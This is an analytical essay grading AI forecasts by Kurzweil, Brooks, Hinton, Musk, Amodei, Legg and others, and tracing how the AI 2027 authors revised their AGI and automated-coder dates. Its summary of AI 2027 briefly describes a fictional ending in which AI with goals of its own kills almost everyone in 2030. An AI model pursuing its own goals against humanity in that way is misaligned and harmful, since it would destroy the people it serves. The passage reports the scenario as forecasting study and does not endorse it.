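Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were less successful than those for 2009. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, as he explained in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, and 34 people made 3,078 assessments. Only 12% were a plain "true", according to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). One reader had lowered the 2009 grades somewhat to guess the result, but the guess of 15 to 20% was still too high. Another had noticed that Kurzweil expected too much change in hardware and biology, such as carbon nanotube computer chips, but did better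 on software. Speech transcription and translation apps had become good enough to fit his descriptions only a few years before 2019.

Kurzweil's own score of 86% has been repeated much more widely than Armstrong's. The programmer Dan Luu, who has reviewed the records of several futurists, notes that people often cite it. One of them is Peter Diamandis, who called it "stunning". Both Diamandis and Kurzweil had a commercial interest in the higher score, because together they had founded Singularity University, where a nine-day course for executives cost $15,000, according to IEEE Spectrum.

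### Rodney Brooks and the date before which nothing happens

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, set himself a stricter routine. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. His eighth review is *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

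Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. Some say "by" a year, and a few say "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He leaves the original wording in place, adds a dated comment when there is news, and colours each date to show whether it was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Anyone can compare the old pages with the new ones. (The comparison turns up one slip. In 2018 he wrote that the first driverless taxi service would come no earlier than 2022, but the tables of 2026 have 2021. It makes no difference to his score.)

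Brooks thinks his predictions have "held up pretty well", though he was a little too optimistic overall. This amuses him because readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic. He admits many errors, including expecting a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in wide use by 2025 and a laboratory robot to be able to carry a parcel from a van into a house not long after that. He thinks neither exists yet. He also mentions a failure that scoring his predictions would not reveal, because he had made none about it. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he started and 582 times eight years later, an increase he "certainly did not foresee".

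The weakness of Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions is that they fail only if the event comes early. If it comes fifty years late, or never, the prediction still counts as correct. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 they had less than 8.5%. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he calls this "a solid prediction" and in the next sentence says that it is "probably wildly optimistic". He thinks his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, are probably wildly optimistic too, but guesses that he will be able to mark them "not wrong" when those years arrive.

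Only one of the 18 predictions in his table on cars has a "by" date. He predicted that a major city would give driverless cars an area to themselves by 2031, and he now considers that prediction "in grave danger". In spaceflight, he expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026. That prediction failed when Blue Origin, one of the two companies in the business, suspended its flights for two years. The "by" dates are much better evidence of his judgement, but there are too few of them to assess it.

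"No earlier than" was a natural form for his 2018 predictions, because he was contradicting executives who promised driverless cars within two or three years. He has kept a chart of twenty such promises, mostly from around 2017. Eighteen have expired, and he marks all eighteen as unfulfilled. His predictions carried a real risk, since a single success before the date he gave would have refuted him.

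### Did Waymo prove Brooks wrong?

Waymo, Google's sister company, may have proved one of Brooks's predictions wrong. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between arbitrary points in a major American city before 2032, even within a limited area. At the start of 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before the date he had given. He gave the prediction a new grade, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking it too pessimistic. He invented the grade for cases where the predicted thing seems to have arrived but isn't what people had expected.

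Brooks's reason is that Waymo's cars get help from people, and he is right that a service like this still depends on them. Staff in a control centre respond when a car requests guidance, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sometimes requested human confirmation first, and so many requests came at once that queues of stationary cars blocked intersections.

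Some readers have objected that Brooks doesn't say how much human help a service can get and still count as driverless. Waymo doesn't publish how often its staff step in, and Brooks says only that people believe it happens every few miles. If one intervention in a thousand miles would also disqualify the service, hardly any service could count as driverless, and his prediction could never be wrong.

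Brooks's grading is a little easier to defend because he defined "driverless" before his grade depended on it. In a January 2019 comment, a year after the prediction but well before the San Francisco service, he wrote that truly driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". This leaves open whether advising a car counts as operating it. Waymo's staff don't steer the cars, but they do give them instructions, such as to ignore a dead traffic light.

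Brooks has better defences in the original text. The prediction required arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, and he complains that Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him right at his house. He also wrote in 2018 that his milestones were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses". Waymo's revenue was about $350 million a year by the end of 2025, but that doesn't show whether it was profitable.

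Brooks's definition, which excludes remote assistance, is consistent in that he applies it to the executives' predictions as well as his own, but it helps him in both cases. If remote assistance were acceptable, some of the executives would have been only a few years late, and Brooks's 2032 prediction would be too pessimistic by eight years. In mid-2026 he accepted remote assistance for a different prediction, that fifty large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, "since the world has changed out from under me". The change did not hurt his record. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026, so it would have to multiply its cities by five in a single year to prove him wrong. The same page leaves the 2032 prediction open, though the relaxed definition would have made it one of his rare misses.

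He was also generous to himself about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as a success for this prediction because they became famous at the right time, though he concedes that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the thing would be. But language models are a form of deep learning, built, as Brooks explains in his 2026 scorecard, from the same kind of network with many more layers. Something new did become popular, as he predicted, but it has not so far replaced deep learning.

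### The State of AI Report

The investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. (The authors of AI 2027 have graded their own scenario too.) The official count on the State of AI Report website, after the 2026 edition, covers 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025:

| Count | Graded | Hits | Partial | Misses | Hits only | With half credit for partials |
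|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2026 edition | 59 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% |
| After the 2026 edition | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The first row comes from an older page of the State of AI Report site. If nobody changed an earlier grade between that page and the newer one, the ten newest predictions produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. That made it a bad year counting only full hits (20%) and a middling one with half credit for partial hits (45%).

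One of the partial hits was a prediction that Americans would turn against data centres and that this would affect the results of the 2026 elections. The State of AI Report page says that opposition to data centres became a campaign issue, and gives partial credit because the forecast also required an effect on the results. A grader who followed Armstrong's rule of marking a prediction exactly as worded might have called it a miss. The 13 partial hits are almost a fifth of the total, so the record is 48% if they all count as misses and 67% if they all count as hits.

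Benaich and his colleagues seem more honest than Kurzweil, even though their score is much lower. They publish a success rate below one half, show the strict figure next to the more lenient one, and get their results within a year, while people still remember what the predictions meant. They also invite readers to vote on each open prediction, which will eventually provide the baseline that most old forecasts lack.

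They don't attach probabilities, though, so the 48% can't show whether they are overconfident. Some of the nine new predictions are also worded more precisely than others. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes one that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable when an AI agent makes a disputed purchase, which anyone will be able to check. Another is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to its model. Some company will very likely claim this about some set of tasks, and the editors will have to decide whether to believe it.

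### Hinton and the radiologists

Some of the best-known AI forecasts are single remarks by prominent people, and no scorecard covers them. Separating the direction from the date helps in judging them, because a forecaster who is right about where a technology is going but names a date a few months too early has made a different mistake from one who is wrong about the direction.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said at a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He added that it might be ten years, and that "people should stop training radiologists now".

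Hinton's five-year deadline fell in 2021 and his ten-year deadline in November 2026. Programs learned to match specialists at finding particular diseases on particular kinds of scan, and hospitals bought them. But hospitals also went on hiring radiologists, and Hinton's advice would have kept students out of a profession that was short of people. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had over 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, and American training programmes offered a record number of places that year.

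Hinton told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was both admitting an error and reinterpreting his claim. The narrower reading is believable for his prediction about the software, because he was talking about what deep learning could learn from large numbers of examples. But it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, which made sense only if reading images was nearly the whole job. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to do and carry out procedures. Hinton was early about what the software could do, but he was wrong about whether hospitals would need more or fewer radiologists, at least within the ten years he allowed.

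### Musk's next year

In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told investors that "next year for sure" the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road, with a software update making existing Teslas driverless. At the start of 2023, two years after the deadline, Brooks put the number at "still solidly zero".

Musk has at least joked about his record. In July 2023 he called himself "the boy who cried FSD" (full self-driving, Tesla's software) and said he might be wrong again. He then revised his forecast with the same optimism as before, predicting that the software would be better than a human driver by the end of the year.

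Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025, with about 30 cars and an employee in the front of each one. Brooks's scorecard records that Musk announced in October that there would be 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, and in November that the fleet would double, which would make about 60. Musk also wanted to be in six more cities by then, including Phoenix and Miami, but Tesla was operating its taxis in none of them when the year ended. He was right about the general direction, since driverless taxis now exist, but his date is already off by six years, which is too much to call slightly early. Waymo also built its driverless taxis by a different route, with expensive sensors and one city at a time.

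In July 2020, Musk told The New York Times that he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024, he wrote that it would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". At the end of 2025, this second prediction was false on most readings, though not absurd. In July of that year, the best AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but a few of the students still scored higher. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be "no later than next year".

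This forecast differs from the one about robotaxis because AI has improved so fast since then. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture that no mathematician had managed to disprove in eighty years. If Musk is a year or two early, his date will still be much more accurate than those of most people who laughed at it. But "smarter" has no resolution criterion. A model that beats every mathematician at proofs but can't run a small shop for a year would satisfy some judges and not others, and Musk hasn't said who the judge is.

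### Amodei's 90% and OpenAI's intern

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on 10 March 2025 that in three to six months "AI is writing 90% of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. The six-month deadline was 10 September 2025.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, or even in the American software industry, the forecast clearly failed. Google, not a slow adopter of the technology, had put the AI-written share of its own code at over 30% that April. In October 2025 Amodei said that some people thought his prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When his interviewer pressed him, he said this varied across Anthropic's teams.

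To test this reading, suppose a sceptic had bet Amodei in March 2025 that his prediction wouldn't come true. The sceptic is unlikely to have expected to pay up because of some teams at Anthropic, the company that makes the model. The claim was a little early even for Anthropic, which told Fortune in January 2026 that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of its code. Still, Amodei was right about the direction. The change he described had hardly begun at most companies in March 2025, and within a year it was far along at those nearest to the technology. Someone who planned for it in 2025 and had to wait would have been better prepared than someone who dismissed it.

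In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an internal goal of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026", running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that "we may totally fail at this goal". Admitting that in advance is rare and makes the announcement more honest, but also less of a forecast, since people can set goals they think they will probably miss.

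September 2026 has passed, and whether OpenAI met the goal depends almost entirely on what counts as an intern. One intern might run experiments that a supervisor has designed, while another might come up with a publishable idea over the summer. A model that can disprove an Erdős conjecture is better at mathematics than any intern, but AI research also involves choosing what to try, running long experiments and noticing when a result is too good to be true. Altman could have named a set of projects and asked outside researchers to compare the model's work with that of real interns. Without such a comparison, OpenAI is the only judge of whether it met its own deadline. The goal for 2028 has the same problem, and much more depends on whether OpenAI meets it.

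### Dates that stayed where they were

A few forecasters have hardly changed their dates. Kurzweil has given 2029 as the date for the Turing test since at least 2002, and he repeated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Many AI researchers thought the date ridiculous when he made the bet with Kapor, but by the mid-2020s it looked cautious beside Musk's and Amodei's. Unlike most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, the bet has detailed rules, which he negotiated with Kapor. They require long interviews with several judges, so the short chats in which language models have already fooled people don't settle it, and Kurzweil won't be able to grade the result himself.

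Shane Legg, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has been almost as steady. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In December 2025 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028, but now for what he calls "minimal AGI".

Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things that people can typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also match the achievements of exceptional people such as a great physicist or composer, to come later. His 2023 definition of AGI was close to that of minimal AGI, so he didn't switch to an easier target at the last moment. It is less certain that minimal AGI is the same milestone as in 2011, because "human-level" could mean the level of an ordinary person or of the best ones, and minimal AGI matches the easier reading. The new definition is a fair clarification, but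 people who say he has predicted "AGI by 2028" for fifteen years should mention it.

Legg kept his date for AGI despite missing his prediction for a step that was supposed to come first. At the end of 2011 he wrote that he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt. Nothing like that existed at the end of 2019. DeepMind's own Gato, which could chat, describe pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, appeared in May 2022 and still couldn't hear. His prediction was two or three years too early.

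That isn't necessarily a mistake, because AI moved faster after 2019 than before. But it makes 2028 a harder test than it seems. AI's abilities have become very uneven. It can now prove things that no mathematician could, but it still fails at some ordinary tasks. Minimal AGI must be able to do what people typically can, so a single persistent gap, such as an inability to learn a new job over several months, would delay it.

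## How have the authors of AI 2027 revised their forecast?

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has changed its dates several times in under two years, moving them both earlier and later, and has usually said why. Legg and Kurzweil, by contrast, have kept nearly the same dates for over a decade. None of the project's dates for AGI has passed yet, so its members, like I. J. Good in the 1960s, have been revising forecasts before they expired. Some of the project's smaller predictions have already come due.

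### What did AI 2027 predict?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI learns to do all of the company's programming early in 2027. The AI then takes over the company's research, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one ending, OpenBrain races against China, and AI with goals of its own kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be safe.

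The authors called AI 2027 their best guess and said they were aiming for accuracy, but they didn't claim that AGI would arrive in 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the authors, said that 2027 was Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, that companies had done little to train it for those, and that no benchmark he could extrapolate would stay unsolved after 2027. By publication, 2027 was still the single year he thought most likely but no longer his median. The authors kept the date because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. They didn't add a note about their longer medians to the scenario's opening page until 22 November 2025.

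### How did the 2021 scenario turn out?

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (August 2021), described each year up to 2026. In the last month of that period, Nardo (2026) sorted the scenario's claims into hits and misses in *Forecasting alpha is running out*.

Kokotajlo's technical predictions did well. He expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then to act as agents, and he expected 2026 to be the age of the AI assistant. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to take about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which Nardo counts as correct. His political and cultural predictions mostly failed. The internet didn't split into separate ideological networks, and AI propaganda didn't surge as he had feared. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that miss ("I basically missed this") and another about AI changing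 people's political opinions.

Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025 that someone who overlooked the date could take the 2021 post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge, and neither he nor Nardo had probabilities to score. Still, few people in 2021 were describing reasoning chatbots in any detail.

In AI 2027, China merges its AI companies into a single project by mid-2026, but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, conceded in August 2026 that its section on that period seemed "more of a miss".

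### Eight years of medians

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published the median AGI forecasts that Kokotajlo and Lifland could find in their records. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row comes from subtracting the year and a half that both men cut from their forecasts in April.

| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
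|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

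Kokotajlo's first two figures are rough medians he reconstructed from the chance he had given human-level AI by 2040, which was 30% and later 40%. The figure for November 2020 is his date for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. The biggest jump in the table, from 2050 to 2030, is therefore partly a change of milestone. But his median for AGI was about 2029 the next summer, so most of the jump was probably a real change in his forecast.

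Kokotajlo's median forecast fell to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had persuaded him that a large gap remained between passing benchmarks and doing real work. He pushed it back further in later revisions as he saw events running somewhat behind the scenario.

Lifland started with a much later forecast, partly because he assumed that people who choose to work on AI safety tend to expect AGI too soon. In 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests, MATH and MMLU, and moved his median ten years earlier. He admits that he forgets exactly why he later moved it to 2038, and he thinks he moved it to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

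In December 2022, Kokotajlo expected AGI in 2027, which was about four and a half years away if "2027" means the middle of the year. Three years later, in January 2026, he thought it was nearly five years away. The expected wait had grown slightly, as it used to in forecasts of fusion power. By April 2026 he had shortened it to just over three years.

### What was wrong with the 2025 model?

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, published alongside the scenario, used a model to predict when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods extended a trend in AI time horizons estimated by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate.

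The forecast depended heavily on the shape of the trend. Lifland gave 45% weight to exponential growth, in which the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and 10% to something slower. His argument for superexponential growth was that a worker who can manage a hundred-year project needs few new skills for a five-hundred-year one.

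If the first doubling of AI's time horizon takes five months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, even infinitely many doublings would take only 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. An AI that starts with a time horizon of one hour would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in 34 months, and one that starts at one minute would take just over 41. Starting with a time horizon one-sixtieth as long adds only seven months, whereas it would add about thirty if every doubling took five months. A forecaster who assumes such a curve will get an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today.

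A critic who writes as titotal raised this objection, among others, in a detailed critique of the model in mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found a few mistakes and some poor explanations, said they would fix most of them, and offered a $500 bounty. They rejected the broader criticism and still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. But Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model and a METR study in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. He told AXRP that the group had put much less work into this model than into its successor.

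The group had also shared a graph with a wrongly drawn time-horizon curve. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared METR's later measurements with that curve and with a central curve from the model. Progress was running at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph and 1.04 times the pace of the model's curve. They deserve credit for reporting both figures, but 0.66 is the right one for judging the forecast as published, because readers saw the curve on the graph.

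In December 2025 the group replaced its model and openly announced that it had revised its forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than before, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The group also changed the milestone from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland considers the new milestone somewhat easier to reach, so directly comparing the old and new dates slightly understates the delay.

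### The dates move earlier again

The next revision moved the forecasts earlier instead of later. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). New AI systems had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Both men had assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

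Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He kept the milestone itself, which is defined by a company's choice between its engineers and its AI, and changed only his estimate of the ability needed to reach it. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, so the lower requirement accounts for perhaps a third of the shift in his forecast.

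In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They no longer relied on time horizons alone, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. One of their new methods extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. They prefer another method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings,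 or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His final date was earlier because the full model also accounts for AI speeding up AI research.

The weak point is the estimate of present uplift. Anthropic's staff had estimated theirs at 4 in April, while a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 and warned that this was probably too low. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement between those figures.

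Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date, and saw this as some reason to be more confident. But the authors admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen estimates that fitted their existing views, in which case the agreement is weaker evidence for that date.

### Is the world keeping up with the scenario?

The group also forecasts by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in AI 2027, then stretching the rest of the story's timeline to match.

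1. Give each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that events are on schedule. In the scenario the leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its pace was roughly a third. Its revenue, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, ran slightly ahead.
2. Average the results. In February 2026 different ways of averaging the categories gave between 58% and 66%, and Lifland and Kokotajlo settled on roughly 65%.
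3. Divide the scenario's remaining times by the pace. The move from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, so it starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the pace, 21 months becomes 32 and 33 becomes 51, so it would run from about December 2027 to the middle of 2029.

In July they added a note that the pace now looked more like 75%, which brings the start forward to about August 2027. The August update gave a range of 70 to 90%, which puts the start between March and October 2027.

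These dates look more exact than the method allows. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% or 84%. The authors reported this but used the less flattering figure. They also doubted that the pace would continue, because companies can't keep increasing their computing power and staff so quickly. Allowing for a slowdown, they moved the February dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

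A more serious problem is that the average combines predictions that matter a lot with ones that matter less. The takeoff in the scenario happens because AI speeds up AI research, and the AI Futures Project itself estimated that this speed-up was at only 17% of the predicted pace. It replied that the grade was arguably too harsh, because METR's study showing that AI slowed programmers down hadn't come out when it published the scenario, so its estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high. That explains the low grade, but the mistaken estimate was part of the forecast.

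### Did the group change what it was grading?

The two grades aren't strictly comparable because the list of predictions changed between February and August. Lifland and colleagues removed older predictions, particularly those about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether AI can fix problems in real software. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Removing this prediction probably raised the August grade, but removing the predictions about computing power, which were mostly on schedule, may have lowered it.

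Removing predictions is a form of reinterpretation because it changes what counts towards success. The group disclosed the removal in one sentence but did not quantify its effect. The change makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, since a benchmark score from mid-2025 helps little with that. But the old misses still count when judging the forecasters, and some of the rise from 65% may be due to the new list.

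The group called public opinion its biggest error. It had expected AI to become a much more prominent public issue, but the survey it had chosen showed no progress toward that. The group wondered whether another measure would have been better, since AI "does seem much more salient today". That may be right, but the group probably wouldn't have looked for another measure if the survey had shown a sharp rise, so the reinterpretation is tentative. Disclosing these doubts while still counting the error was much better than quietly changing surveys.

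A third change was to what the forecasts assume about delays. Earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention, but the authors hadn't thought much about this, and some had been assuming no such delays. From August, all their dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is reinterpretation too, but the group disclosed it, admitted that the old wording was misleading, and said it had edited the documents.

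The group added this condition before its AGI dates expired, so it wasn't rescuing a forecast that had already failed. But if governments or companies now slow AI down, the forecasts will be void rather than wrong, and the group hasn't said how much of a slowdown would void them. The condition also makes comparisons with earlier dates less reliable, because a forecaster who stops allowing for government delays should give an earlier date even if AI hasn't advanced.

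### What did the newspapers report?

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction of doom. The AI Futures Project found that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had all compared the scenario's date of 2027, which was a mode (the single most likely year), with the new model's output when every parameter was set to its median. The newspapers presented that output as Kokotajlo's view, but it was based on Lifland's parameters, which the model's website showed by default.

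On a like-for-like basis, Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. The group had stated on the website whose parameters it was showing, but later made Kokotajlo's the default.

Nine months later, on 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) repeated the mistake in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reporting that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2034 in January. Both years are wrong. The article also gives 2034 as his date for superintelligence, a later milestone, which may be how the confusion arose. By October he had also moved his dates earlier twice, and his median for the Automated Coder was thirteen months away.

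### Back to 2027

Four weeks after that article, the group shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown in development. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave AGI, as defined above, a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

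The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on a combined set of tests 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI 2027 group calculated that its 2025 scenario reaches this speed around April 2027, five months later.

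In this revision, the authors acknowledged that the result was unlikely under their model, which even with Kokotajlo's parameters had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. They looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. In December 2025 they had moved their dates later, largely because they expected less of a speed-up from AI before full coding automation, and if METR is right, they overcorrected.

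The methods behind the group's new forecast give dates more than a year apart. Its full model, restricted to futures that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extrapolating the quality of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. Outsiders also can't check the most important input. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers can see the curve behind the 1.9 but have to trust METR on the 80%.

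Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt that AI explains so much of the speed-up. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more computing power for experiments, and METR hadn't ruled out this extra computing power as a major cause. He also thought the uplift figures from Anthropic's staff, who had reported 12 in an informal poll, were far too high. He calculated that even an uplift of 7 would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. A survey at OpenAI suggested an uplift closer to 1.3.

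Tadepalli's other objection is that METR's study of how fast AI is improving at Anthropic doesn't show that a Superhuman AI Researcher would soon lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field. People who expected that step to be slow therefore have no reason to change their minds. This objection counts against the group's forecast for AGI more than its forecast for AI research.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objected that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons in the original scenario were more than 100 times as long as those in data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. The wrongly drawn curve may explain part of this gap, but not most of it, because time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were still 33 and 41 times as long as those in the company data.

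Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many people were making updates they should have made months earlier from what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said.

According to the title of the November update, the intelligence explosion looks like happening in 2027 "After All". If it does, the 2025 scenario will deserve a lot of credit, but the median of December 2030 that Kokotajlo gave in January 2026 will have been too late. If it doesn't, the January forecast may look better than the November one. Kokotajlo shouldn't get credit for whichever date turns out to be closest.

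It may also be hard to tell whether the new milestone has arrived, because it depends on what a company would prefer, and no company is likely to fire all its researchers to find out. A survey could be a practical substitute. In the OpenAI survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest AI instead of going back to an older model, GPT-5.2. If researchers at a leading company said they would give up all their colleagues to avoid working without AI, the group would have a good case that its Superhuman AI Researcher had arrived.

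## What did forecasters do when AI arrived before their date?

The AI Futures Project has predicted some developments too early and others too late. Most other people who made numerical forecasts about AI in 2024 and 2025 expected it to improve more slowly than it did. A forecast that is too slow can do as much harm as one that is too fast, because it leaves people who rely on it unprepared. It tends to get less attention, though, because critics remember a promised machine that never came, while few people look up an old forecast of 2054 when the event happens in 2026.

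### How far off were they?

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. Nineteen months later, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked what he and several groups had expected against what had happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. He judged company leaders mostly too optimistic, but only a little, and anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen would have done quite well. Musk's record on robotaxis is worse than that, but Todd was judging recent claims about AI models.

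| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
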